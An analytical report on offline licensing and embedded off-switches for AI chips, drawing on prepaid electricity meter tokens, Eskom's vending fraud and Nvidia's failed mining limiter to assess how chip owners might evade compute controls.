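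The owner might also attack the part that stops the chip. Petrie says only that the defense depends on how the manufacturer builds it, and O'Gara and colleagues list ways to get around throttling as a subject for further research. Throttling that only slows chips can also leave an owner of many chips with useful capacity. According to Ansari, the RAND report describes a scheme in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires. A cluster of 100,000 such chips with expired licenses would still have the capacity of 1,000 licensed ones.

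### One chip's count and the size of a training run

Even a perfect meter measures only its own chip, whose work is a tiny part of the total in a large training run.

A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a training run of that size were split evenly across 100,000 chips, each would perform 10^21 operations. Running at full speed, with the assumed peak of 500,000 operations per cycle, each chip would use two of Petrie's example licenses in about 13.6 days.

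Suppose instead that 1,000 companies have 100 of these chips each, and every company trains its own small model for the same 13.6 days. Each chip again performs 10^21 operations and uses two licenses, but the largest single job is now 10^23 operations, a thousandth as large as before. Each chip's count is the same in both cases.

For the same reason, an authorizer cannot just put the legal threshold into each chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof limits on operations as one mechanism. A limit of 10^26 operations per chip would never stop the large run, because no chip in it performs anywhere near that many. A limit of 10^21 would stop the chips at the end of the run, but it would also stop every chip at the thousand small companies.

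The authorizer can add up the licenses it has issued to each owner. The total shows how much computation that owner could have done, but not whether it went into one model, twenty models or answering customers' questions. To find that out, the authorizer also needs to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues link the volume of data a chip exchanges with other chips to both distributed training and distributed inference, in which several chips run a finished model together. Measuring that volume would narrow down the possibilities but not settle the question.

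FlexHEG, the proposal to enclose each AI chip with a security processor, goes further. The processor would monitor instructions and data transfers and keep verifiable records of the computation that went into a model. Ansari notes that these records would have to avoid counting the same operations twice. Petrie's simpler license does not need this monitoring or these records, because its purpose is to stop unapproved owners from using chips at all. The license would be a poor tool for limiting how large a model an approved owner may train.

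### How close on-chip metering is

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed proposals for controlling AI hardware and rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. He rated on-chip metering of floating-point operations as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He based the ratings on published literature, not tests on chips, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

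Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt existing counters. According to the RAND report, Nvidia's H100 can count operations, instructions, memory accesses and data transfers to other chips, and measure its power use. A manufacturer could add logic that stops the chip when it reaches a maximum set by a license. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a hostile owner, because engineers built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

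Another design spreads metering across thousands of small security blocks, as in the embedded off-switch proposal. Each block would have its own allowance and control a piece of logic that the chip needs. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks would be exposed across the chip's surface, with no shared enclosure to protect them.

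FlexHEG instead puts the enforcement in a single processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. One processor is easier to protect physically, but the whole system depends on it. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would also pass through this processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much that would slow the chip down.

Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for regulation within a country, where data center operators cooperate, and using enclosed processors to verify international agreements. He relies on the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips would be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

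Ansari's rating is for hardware that counts operations, whereas Petrie's estimate of three months for a proof of concept is for firmware that counts cycles, so the two are compatible. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version. An authorizer could have a meter soon, but probably not one that withstands a determined owner.

### Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand, the commercial precedent for offline licensing, began in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon, according to TechSpot. Customers could unlock features such as accelerators built into server processors. The system could also report usage in signed certificates.

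Intel appears to have abandoned the program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* cites a report by the technology site Phoronix that Intel is discontinuing it, and says the public code repository was archived in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the feature was available on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors but is missing from Xeon 6. These reports infer that the program has ended from the archived code and the missing feature, and do not cite an announcement by Intel.

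In April 2026, five months after the archiving, Ansari still repeated RAND's comparison of offline licensing with Intel's "commercially viable" product, a description that looks out of date. HotHardware and TechSpot suggest that customers disliked paying to unlock hardware they had already bought. If so, On Demand failed because of its pricing.

On Demand shows that a manufacturer can put a license check into a server processor it sells in volume. It is weaker evidence for the usage meter, because a permanent activation needs no running count, and a signed usage report lets the seller bill the customer but does not stop the processor. The processor's basic functions also worked without a license, so a fault in the licensing system would have disabled only some extra features. The same fault would stop all work on an AI chip that needs a license for everything it does.

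### Prepaid electricity meters

Prepaid electricity meters are a closer match, because they limit consumption, run offline and sit in the customer's home. Utilities in more than 40 countries use meters that follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS). When a customer pays, the utility's vending system creates a token, a 20-digit encrypted number that contains an amount of credit for that customer's meter. The customer types the token into the meter, which decrypts it with a secret decoder key and adds the credit. The meter then deducts credit as the household uses electricity, and cuts the supply when the credit runs out.

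Each token also contains an identifier. The STS Association, which manages the standard, defines it as the number of minutes between the start of 1993 and when the vending system created the token. The meter keeps a list of the identifiers of tokens it has accepted, and rejects any token whose identifier is already on the list or is too old compared with those on it.

Only the vending system needs a clock for this, because the meter just compares numbers. The identifier works like the license ID in Petrie's design. But a meter that keeps a list of identifiers can accept two tokens that a customer enters in the wrong order, while a chip that stores only the largest ID would reject the older one.

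### The rollover of November 2024

The identifier has 24 bits, so it can take 2^24, or 16,777,216, values. These count minutes from the start of 1993, and the last one fell at 20:15 on 24 November 2024. The next identifier would have been zero, and meters would have rejected every newly bought token as an old one.

The STS Association solved the problem by counting from a later date, 1 January 2014, and clearing the list of identifiers in every meter. Without that list, a meter would have no record of the tokens it had accepted, and customers could have entered them again. Every meter therefore received a new decoder key at the same time. Tokens encrypted for the old key no longer work, so the meter doesn't need a record of them.

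This is a large-scale example of a safe state reset. An AI chip that has lost its record of used licenses could start again in the same way, provided the authorizer replaces the key the chip uses to check licenses and the owner cannot restore the old key.

The update did not require a network connection. In South Africa, Sol Plaatje Municipality's *TID Update* told residents they would receive two extra 20-digit codes with their usual token and should enter them one after the other. Field teams visited other homes.

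Enlit World's *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover* reported about 70 million STS meters, belonging to more than 500 utilities. According to the STS Association's *Chairman's Report* (2024), 1,922 organizations had meters to reset, and six months before the deadline the association had still been unable to notify 21 percent of them.

South Africa had about 12 million of the meters, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2024). Most belonged to Eskom, the state electricity company. Enlit World reported around the deadline that about two million Eskom meters were still outstanding. Three days after the deadline, Eskom (2024) announced that it had converted all its customers, and corrected its customer base from 6.91 million to 7.25 million. But in its statement, as quoted in SAnews' *Eskom hails meter upgrade project as a success*, Eskom said that only about 5.5 million customers were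 buying electricity with the new key. The claim to have converted everyone probably refers to Eskom's own records, not the meters in people's homes. By January 2025 the number using the new key had risen to 5.64 million, or 78 percent, according to Daily Maverick's *Eskom to get tough on illegal connections with fines and prosecution* (2025).

A meter without the update kept its existing credit but accepted no more. The STS Association kept the update codes available for a limited time after the deadline, so customers who missed it could still get their meters working again.

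Most of the remaining Eskom customers were "zero buyers", households with a meter but no recorded purchases. Some of the homes may have been empty, while other households may have bypassed the meter or used illegal tokens. Eskom said it would audit all such households. The deadline had also brought about 400,000 zero buyers back as paying customers. An authorizer of AI chips could similarly look for chips with no license requests. If a company owns 10,000 chips and has requested no licenses for 2,000 of them, those chips could be in storage, broken, sold or running without licenses.

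Using 32 bits instead of 24 would have avoided the rollover, because an identifier in minutes would then have lasted more than 8,000 years. The new count also has 24 bits, so STS meters will have the same problem again in November 2045. People type tokens by hand, so a token has room for only 20 digits and its designers had to save space. A license for an AI chip is a file, so its ID can be much longer.

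### Fraudulent tokens in South Africa

In December 2024, less than a month after the rollover, Eskom disclosed that people had used its online vending system to generate illegal tokens in bulk. It suspected some of its own staff were involved, according to MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached*. Eskom (2025) later confirmed that it had found weaknesses in the system's physical security and cybersecurity, and had suspended employees implicated in the fraud.

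The meters that accepted these tokens were working correctly, because a token from the real vending system has the right encryption and a new identifier whether or not anyone has paid for it. The scheme failed because it relied on the vending system to create tokens only for genuine sales. Offline licensing similarly relies on the authorizer's computers to sign only approved licenses. Someone who can make those computers sign an unapproved license does not need to steal the signing key.

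Eskom restricted access to the system, introduced weekly reports on irregularities and began to acquire a replacement. In January 2026 it said that there had been no new breaches and that vending fraud had fallen to "very low levels" (The Citizen, *Eskom confirms no new breaches of its online vending system (OVS)*). The tokens already in circulation remained a problem. Eskom's latest annual report says that the exposure from their future use "cannot be reliably measured" (quoted in Mawson, 2026, *Eskom's R30bn profit can't outrun R6bn electricity theft*). Eskom does not know how many illegal tokens exist or how many of them customers have already used.

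Eskom lost 6.6 billion rand in the year to March 2026 through illegal connections, meter tampering and illegal tokens combined. It has not published a separate figure for the tokens.

A new decoder key makes all earlier tokens useless. Midvaal, a South African municipality, said its meters rejected tokens from unauthorized sellers once it had completed the key change (Creamer Media, 2024). The tokens that still worry Eskom must therefore be for the new key, or for meters that never received it. Changing the key does not prevent new fraud if the same people can still use the vending system.

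An authorizer of AI chips could detect this type of fraud by comparing the licenses it approved with those that chips have used. Petrie's license IDs would make the comparison easy. If the authorizer's records end at license 40 for a chip, and the chip's attestation gives 43 as the largest ID used, someone has signed licenses without approval. The staff who issue licenses must not be able to edit the record of approvals, or they could hide the difference. Eskom is moving towards a similar check. According to Mawson, it uses data from connected smart meters to detect illegal tokens, although it installed 24 percent fewer of these meters in the year than its target of 800,000.

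### What carries over to AI chips

The electricity meters show that offline permission can work on tens of millions of devices held by their users, and that people can deliver it without a network. A few million AI chips would be a modest number compared with 70 million meters. The lessons about identifiers, key changes and vending fraud also apply directly, because the logic is the same for a chip.

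The evidence on physical security applies less well to chips. A customer who bypasses an electricity meter gets free power for one building, while a company that finds a cheap way around a chip's meter could use it on a whole cluster. But a chip's meter can be on the same silicon as the arithmetic units, which makes routing work around it much harder than running a cable around an electricity meter.

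A utility can also afford some theft. Eskom made a profit of 30.3 billion rand in the same year that it lost 6.6 billion to theft and tampering. An authorizer that wants to prevent a dangerous training run can tolerate far fewer failures, because if 10 percent of 100,000 chips escape control, their owner still has a cluster of 10,000.

The electricity company can also compare the amount of power it sends to a district with the amount it has sold there. A large gap is evidence of theft even if every meter in the district looks normal. An authorizer can't make this comparison, because it does not supply the computation and cannot measure the total from outside. The nearest substitute is the data center's electricity consumption, but measuring that would require the owner's cooperation or an inspector.

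Petrie's licenses, like STS tokens, are vulnerable to stockpiling. Creating an STS token doesn't require a request from the meter, so a dishonest employee can create thousands in advance and sell them later. The meter will accept them as long as it keeps the same key and has not accepted newer tokens that make them too old.

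## Licenses that answer a random challenge

A chip can prevent its owner from stockpiling licenses by drawing a random number and accepting only a license signed for that number. Nobody can prepare the license before the chip draws the number. With this design, the chip needs no calendar clock and no protected record of past licenses.

### A request at every start

In the simplest version, which Petrie proposed in 2024 as a fallback for chips without spare protected memory, the chip sends a random request each time it starts. A server can sign the request immediately if the regulator has already approved the chip.

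The random data does not identify the chip, so the signed reply should also include the chip's device ID. Otherwise, an approved owner could get a reply for a smuggled chip by claiming its request came from one of his own chips.

Petrie acknowledges that the exchange makes the system more complex. It also relies on a single piece of firmware to generate the random number, check the signature and keep the allowance.

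### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025) proposes building this exchange into the chip's circuits, using thousands of security blocks that each perform it separately. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data.

A block goes through the following steps.

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero and the part it controls does not work. The block draws a 128-bit nonce.
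2. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs each nonce and returns the signed messages as licenses.
4. Each block checks its license against a public key built into the block, and adds the specified amount to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one for each operation it permits. At zero, it stops the part it controls.

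The circuits that carry these messages do not have to be secure, because the block rejects the license if someone alters the nonce or the license on the way.

The design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a harder case.

The public key is part of the chip's physical layout, so nobody can misprogram it after manufacture, but the authorizer also cannot replace it the way utilities replaced the keys in prepaid electricity meters. A thief who obtains the private key can license every chip built with the matching public key for as long as those chips last. The paper therefore suggests using different keys for different batches and requiring signatures from several parties. The authorizer also needs backups of its keys in several places,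 because destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips.

### How large the blocks would be

Each block is estimated to need under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would fill about 0.5 percent of an H100. Most of those transistors are in the circuit that checks signatures, whose 9,000 gates need 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator can be as small as 70 transistors.

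The gate count comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, by Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter. Their circuit has 8,958 gates, but it uses a 163-bit elliptic curve, which is weaker than current standards require. A stronger curve would need a larger circuit. Ansari also thinks the transistor budget "appears tight" once a designer adds protection against induced errors and against attackers who measure the circuit's timing or power use. He bases this on experience with smartcards and payment terminals.

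The estimate is therefore probably too low, but even if each block took 120,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

Checking a signature is also fast enough. Wenger and Hutter's circuit needs 285,000 clock cycles for its main calculation, and a signature check takes about two such calculations. At an assumed 100 million cycles per second, the check would take about six milliseconds.

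### Old licenses and stored licenses

A block keeps its nonce and allowance only in its internal working memory. If the owner cuts the power, the block loses both, and at the next start it draws a different nonce and sets its allowance to zero. The old license still has a valid signature, but the block rejects it because it was signed for the previous nonce. A state reset therefore gains the owner nothing unless the owner can write to the block's internal memory.

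The block also has to discard each nonce before it credits the license. Otherwise, the owner could load the same license twice without a reset.

An old license could work again only if a block happened to draw the same nonce a second time. The paper assumes 36 trillion earlier licenses, which corresponds to 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses a day for five years. (Its footnote lists 1,000 blocks per chip, which would give a tenth as many.) A 128-bit nonce has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier license is

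3.65 × 10^13 / 3.4 × 10^38 ≈ 10^-25.

An owner can get more attempts by restarting the chip, but a match would still be very unlikely. If all 10 billion blocks drew a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of even one match would be about one in six million.

The authorizer also cannot sign a license for a nonce that no block has drawn yet. A dishonest employee therefore could not prepare licenses in bulk in advance, which is possible with prepaid electricity tokens. He would need access to the signing system each time his customer's chips needed new licenses.

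The owner may still be able to build up a large allowance inside the blocks, because the paper lets each license add to the allowance and sets no maximum. The nonces in the main design do not identify the chip they came from. Suppose an owner has approval for 10,000 chips and receives a day's licenses for each one every day. If he leaves half the chips off and gives their licenses to the other half, each running chip will have 30 days of work in reserve after a month. Limiting the allowance in each block, perhaps to two days' worth, would prevent this. A power cut would also erase the reserve.

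An approved owner could also use his licenses on smuggled chips and leave his own switched off. The number of licenses would still limit his total work, but the authorizer could not control which chips he used. The block could prevent this by storing a permanent chip ID and checking that the signed license includes it. A 20-bit ID is enough to tell a million chips apart.

### The random source

A block keeps no record of past nonces, so it cannot detect a repeat. The design therefore depends on its random number generator, as a counter-based design depends on its counter.

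Petrie proposes a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. Tiny variations in its timing provide the random bits. But the chip's owner controls its temperature and power supply, and both can affect the timing.

If only 40 of the 128 bits were unpredictable, a nonce would have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Anyone who had collected the 36 trillion earlier licenses could then answer almost any nonce. If the generator kept producing the same value, a single license would work indefinitely.

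Hardware random number generators sometimes fail without warning. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7055, October 2025* (2025) reported that an instruction for obtaining random numbers on some AMD processors could return zero too often while signaling success. Software that trusted the signal could therefore use a number that was not random. AMD rated the flaw high severity, and its suggested workarounds included treating zero as a failure and trying again.

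A security block should test the output of its random number generator and refuse to work if the numbers don't look random. But later updates can't correct a flaw in the block's fixed circuits, so the manufacturer has to find it before production.

The paper also suggests combining several random sources. If the sources are independent, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of them is. Sources that share a power supply may not be independent, because one disturbance could affect them all.

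### Gating and the local count

An owner might be able to run useful work on circuits that no block controls. The paper proposes auditing the chip's layout and ensuring that several blocks control every path for computation or data.

The arrangement of the blocks determines how many an attacker has to defeat. Suppose all 10,000 blocks must work for the chip to produce a correct result, and an attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of defeating each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker will defeat all the blocks on only about one chip in 22,000 (0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045).

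If each block controls only one processing core, however, an attacker gains some usable capacity with each block he defeats. A chip can work without all its cores, and chipmakers already sell processors with a few faulty ones switched off. The paper says in one place that an attacker would have to get past every block, and in another that he would have to disable most of them. The answer depends on the chip's layout, which nobody has designed yet.

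The calculation also assumes that defeating one block does not help with the next, which is reasonable for physical changes to individual circuits. According to the paper, the circuits on advanced chips are too small for most common editing tools, and a designer could place the security transistors next to the ones they control, so that tampering would risk damaging the chip. But a logical error in the block's design would be in all 10,000 copies.

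Ansari agrees that editing chips one at a time would be uneconomic even for a state. He worries more about a state altering the design or the manufacturing process, because the change would affect an entire production run. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of chips and photographing their circuits. If 1 percent of the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. The inspectors would still have to spot the change among billions of transistors.

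Each block's allowance also has to be accurate, because an attacker who could raise it or stop it from falling would not need a license. The paper suggests keeping several copies of the count in each block and resetting the allowance if a sensor detects an attempt to cause errors.

The count measures operations, so a "one-day" license lasts a day only if the chip works at the assumed rate. The authorizer can therefore limit how much more work a diverted chip does, but cannot know when it will stop. Some blocks will also be busier than others, and the first to use up its license will stop its part of the chip, so the authorizer has to make the licenses large enough for the busiest block.

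### Three alternative blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests putting several types of block on each chip, because identical blocks share any design flaw. An attacker would then have to defeat every type.

Without random numbers, the block builds each nonce from its own ID and a count of the licenses it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, using one bit per license, and the paper allows 2,000 bits for daily licenses over five years. If all 10,000 blocks were of this type, the chip would need 20 million antifuses.

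Restarts use up bits too. Burning an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and according to the paper, an attacker might disable that supply. The count would then stay the same and the old license would work again, so the block should confirm that the bit has changed before it credits the license.

These nonces are also predictable, so an authorizer, or a dishonest employee, could sign a year's licenses in advance. This type of block therefore does not prevent stockpiling, and the chip would also need blocks that use random numbers.

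A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the signature method in the main design, so an alternative replaces public-key cryptography with AES-256, a standard encryption method in which both sides have the same secret key. The block stores a 256-bit key in antifuses and still generates random nonces. Each block should have its own key, so that extracting one key does not unlock other blocks. For 10 billion blocks, the authorizer would have to protect 320 gigabytes of keys.

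The paper gives the area of a protected AES circuit as 20 square micrometers on an older, 40-nanometer manufacturing process. This must be a mistake, because that area holds only a few dozen logic gates, and even compact AES circuits need thousands. The paper cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which describes a circuit at least 55 percent smaller than the best earlier design of its kind. The paper's conclusion that the blocks would fit is still plausible, because a protected AES circuit with 6,000 gates would need about 24,000 transistors, fewer than the signature circuit in the main design.

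One design uses no cryptography. The authorizer and the block share 10,000 secret random bits, which the manufacturer writes into antifuses before the chip leaves a trusted facility. The block's nonce selects 50 of these bits, and a valid license must contain their values.

Every license reveals some of the secret, so the paper proposes monthly licenses. It allows for 100 licenses over five years, each revealing at most 50 bits, for a total of at most 5,000. An attacker who knew half the secret would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits for a new license, which would take roughly 2^25 (34 million) attempts. With a one-second delay per attempt, this would take about a year.

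That estimate is too optimistic if the block draws a new nonce on request or after a restart. The number of unknown bits varies from one nonce to the next, and about one nonce in 6,500 would include 12 or fewer, which take at most 4,096 attempts to guess. A larger secret would solve this. If it had 100,000 bits, the licenses would reveal only 5 percent of it, and a typical nonce would include 47 or 48 unknown bits.

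| Type of block | What it stores permanently | License period in the paper | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | A public key | Half a day, in the nonce calculation | The random source and the signature method |
| No random numbers | A public key, an ID and 2,000 antifuse bits for the count | One day | Antifuses that the block can always burn |
| No public-key cryptography | A 256-bit secret key | Not specified | The random source and the secrecy of the key |
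| No cryptography | 10,000 secret bits | One month | The random source and the size of the secret |

More blocks also give a lawful owner's chip more ways to fail. If each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that stops the chip, about 1 percent of chips will fail, or about 1,000 for an owner of 100,000. Petrie expects manufacturers to manage this risk with methods they already use for other parts of a chip.

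### Licensing an air-gapped cluster

Suppose an air-gapped cluster has 10,000 chips, each with 10,000 blocks of the main type. One round of licensing then involves 100 million nonces, which take up 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. If the authorizer replies with 64-byte signatures, a common size, the licenses take up another 6.4 gigabytes. A courier can carry both on a portable drive.

If the round trip takes six hours, the owner should send the nonces at least six hours before the allowance runs out. If the power fails while the courier is away, every block loses its nonce, and the 100 million licenses the courier brings back are useless. The chips then have to generate new nonces, and the owner has to wait another six hours. The rule that prevents stockpiling also prevents the owner from keeping spare licenses for a power cut.

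The paper suggests making licenses last for days and arranging a backup channel, such as a satellite link. Both measures help when the ordinary connection fails, but a power cut ends even a long license.

The outgoing data is a security concern for the owner because random nonces look the same as encrypted data, so a guard who checks the drive cannot tell whether someone has hidden stolen files among them. The paper notes this problem but estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes, enough for only about 600 nonces. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

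Signing is the authorizer's main burden. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block were licensed twice a day, the authorizer would have to produce about 231,000 signatures a second. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in specialized security hardware, and the authorizer might need many such devices to keep up.

A designer could reduce the traffic with a hash tree, which lets one hash cover many values. The chip would combine its 10,000 nonces into a single 32-byte top hash, and the authorizer would sign only that. The cluster would then send 320 kilobytes per round instead of 1.6 gigabytes. Each block would need additional circuits to check that its own nonce was part of the signed tree. The blocks would also have to reject any tree with more than 14 levels, which is enough for 16,384 nonces. Otherwise, an owner could put the nonces from all their chips into one tree and license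 them with a single signature.

The 2024 firmware version avoids most of this traffic because each chip sends only one request. The requests for 10,000 chips would fit in an email, but this version has a single point of failure on each chip.

### Prototypes and criticism

No prototype of the embedded off-switch appears to exist as of December 2026. Ansari rates both hardware off-switches and on-chip metering as "requires R&D" in his April 2026 review, the most detailed independent assessment.

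He warns that attackers could extract secrets from small cryptographic circuits by measuring their power use. This criticism applies more to the AES variant than to the main design, where a block holds no secret because it only checks signatures with a public key. His warning about voltage changes that corrupt the license check or the allowance applies to every type of block.

The closest working design comes from a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). It is a circuit that disables or slows a graphics processor when it receives an authenticated message. Forzani implemented it for two processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, as a hardware description, the form engineers use before manufacturing a chip. The circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected replayed ones. Checking a message took about 1,376 cycles, and the cryptographic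 part would occupy less than a millionth of the chip.

Forzani's results show that a small authentication circuit can control a processor, but they do not test Petrie's main idea. Forzani's switch relies on a stored secret key and a replay counter, and the processor keeps running until it receives a stop message. This defends against an AI system that tries to escape control, but an owner who wanted to keep using a smuggled chip could block the message. Nobody has yet shown that thousands of blocks can control a large AI chip without slowing it down or leaving some path uncovered.

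Nvidia objects to hardware kill switches in general. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, Reber argues that they "create single points of failure" and would be permanent flaws that users could not control. He was writing particularly about switches that could disable a chip remotely without its user's knowledge. An owner would know about an offline license, because he has to request it.

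With Petrie's many blocks, an attacker cannot unlock a chip by defeating only one. A lawful owner still faces single points of failure, because all of the owner's chips depend on the authorizer's keys and on a block design that nobody can change after manufacture.

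## When the firmware that reads the clock or counter is compromised

A monotonic counter only supplies a number. Firmware has to read that number, compare it with the license and stop the chip if the two conflict. In the three-run example, the counter correctly stands at 103 when the owner puts back a record that contains 100. Firmware that skips the comparison will accept the old record even though nobody has tampered with the counter. An accurate clock doesn't help either if the firmware ignores the date.

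### From boot code to halt

An offline license depends on a chain of steps, and each step relies on the ones before it.

| Link | What it must do | What the owner gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Check the firmware's signature before running it | He can run any firmware, including a version without license rules |
| Firmware | Apply the license rules without errors | He can use the same flaw on every chip that runs that release |
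| Stored value | Hold the latest license ID or count | Old licenses work again |
| Comparison | Reject a license that is not new | The chip accepts a license that it should refuse |
| Halt | Stop the chip's useful work | The chip refuses the license but keeps computing |

A failure early in the chain does the most damage, because an owner who can run his own firmware does not need to attack the counter, the comparison or the halt.

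In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how this chain works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia publishes few details, so they combined its patents, a forum post by one of its engineers and their own recordings of messages between the chip and its driver, the software a computer uses to control its graphics processor (GPU). According to their reconstruction, the H100 starts as follows.

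1. On boards that have one, a separate controller made by Microchip checks the firmware of a small processor inside the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor.
2. Permanent boot code in that processor checks the same firmware again.
3. The Foundation Security Processor checks a short piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip.
4. That short piece checks the main firmware and starts it.
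5. The GPU System Processor starts another security processor, which probably signs the chip's attestations.

The firmware in steps 3 and 4 usually comes with Nvidia's driver, which loads it from the owner's computer. If Nvidia put the license rules in this firmware, the owner would supply the file that contains them. The signature would prevent him from changing the file, but only rollback protection would prevent him from supplying an older signed version. The product brief that Petrie relies on describes a check of the firmware in the GPU's permanent memory, so an authorizer would need to confirm that rollback protection also covers the firmware loaded by the driver.

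### Commands from the owner's computer

Even unaltered firmware receives its commands from a computer that the owner controls. Gu and colleagues studied Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the machine's operator. In that mode, the driver is trusted because it runs in the customer's protected virtual machine. But a license limits the customer's use, so an authorizer can't trust a driver that the customer controls.

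Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the content of commands to the GPU System Processor but leaves most of the information about the command queue exposed. Someone who controls the host computer might therefore reorder, repeat or omit commands. A command that adds cycles to the allowance must not work twice, so the firmware should check an ID inside the protected content rather than assume that the queue delivers each command once.

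They also tried to read roughly 4.2 million addresses through which the host can reach the GPU's registers, the small storage cells that hold settings and status. With confidential computing on, 1,042 addresses returned a value. With it off, about 333,000 (8 percent) did, and in that mode the host's administrator can also change registers. Nvidia has not published what most of these registers do. The scan did not show that any of them is dangerous, but before relying on a usage meter, an authorizer would need evidence that none of them can reset it.

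The H100 can store the setting that turns on confidential computing in a rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU. This is reasonable for a feature the customer wants. But an owner could turn off a setting that requires a license if it were stored the same way, so the manufacturer would have to put that setting in a fuse.

### What the firmware ratchet leaves open

Secure boot accepts every release that the manufacturer has signed, including flawed ones. The firmware ratchet blocks releases numbered below its current value, *m*, but the chip will still run any signed release numbered *m* or higher.

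Suppose release 6 has a flaw that lets an owner skip the license check, and release 7 corrects it.

| State of the chip | Ratchet | Can the owner run release 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Still on release 5 | 5 | Yes, by installing it |
| On release 6 | 6 | Yes |
| On release 7, ratchet not raised | 5 | Yes, by going back to it |
| On release 7, ratchet raised | 7 | No |

The flaw therefore affects chips that have never run release 6. Petrie points out that an owner could exploit such a release indefinitely on any chip last updated before that release came out. He recommends testing each release thoroughly and raising the ratchet with every security fix. Manufacturers have a reason to delay raising the ratchet, because doing so prevents a customer whose work fails under the new release from returning to the old one.

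The owner has to install the corrected firmware, at least on an air-gapped chip. An authorizer can refuse new licenses until the chip's attestation shows the higher ratchet. This works if the flawed release still needs genuine licenses, but if the flaw lets the chip run without any, the owner can ignore the refusal and the authorizer has no other way to stop the chip remotely.

Petrie suggests other incentives for updating, such as making updates a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. These might persuade a cloud company that buys chips every year, but a smuggler has no warranty to lose. The flexHEG proposal for compulsory updates would put more pressure on smugglers, but the security processor that enforces the updates has its own firmware, which could also be compromised.

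### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021, Nvidia tried to make its GeForce RTX 3060 gaming card less attractive to people who mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card detected mining and halved its speed. Less than a month later, Nvidia released a driver that removed the restriction.

*NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that Nvidia sent driver 470.05 to developers and people testing early versions of Windows. Two technology sites found that the RTX 3060 mined at full speed with it. Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations, and withdrew the driver.

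The withdrawal did not affect the copies people already had. Existing cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and it had no expiry date, so their owners could keep using it. Before this one mistaken release, every RTX 3060 driver had contained the limiter, so miners had gained nothing by going back to an older one.

The failure was only partial. The driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and other checks still worked, including one for the narrow data connections typical of mining machines. But Smith estimated that an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day, which gave buyers a reason to keep the faulty driver.

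To correct the problem, Nvidia announced that products shipped from mid-May 2021 would require at least driver 466.27, which contained an updated limiter. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned a fuse or two in the new cards so that they would reject older start-up firmware, which let the firmware require a newer driver. Nvidia did not confirm this. Later that month it extended the limiter to three more models, whose firmware would not work with any driver older than 466.71, according to Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (2021). Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, the company's own announcement, limited the change to newly manufactured cards, so cards already sold were not changed.

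The faulty driver had a higher number (470.05) than the corrected one (466.27) because Nvidia develops several series of drivers at once. A ratchet that compared only these numbers would have accepted the faulty driver as newer. Firmware with license rules therefore needs a separate security number that rises with each correction, whatever the release number.

Petrie expects his license rules to be simpler to write than the mining limiter. But Nvidia's problem in March 2021 was that it signed and distributed the wrong code, not that it had trouble recognizing mining, so simpler rules would not have prevented it. A manufacturer could sign development versions with a separate key that ordinary chips reject, and could test the exact file it is about to release on an ordinary chip with no license.

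The limiter was in a consumer product, and its failure did Nvidia little harm beyond embarrassment. A chipmaker might take more care with firmware that enforces export controls, but Petrie doubts that this would be enough, since chipmakers also want to keep costs low and avoid disrupting customers. He recommends reviews and attempted attacks by people with no connection to the manufacturer.

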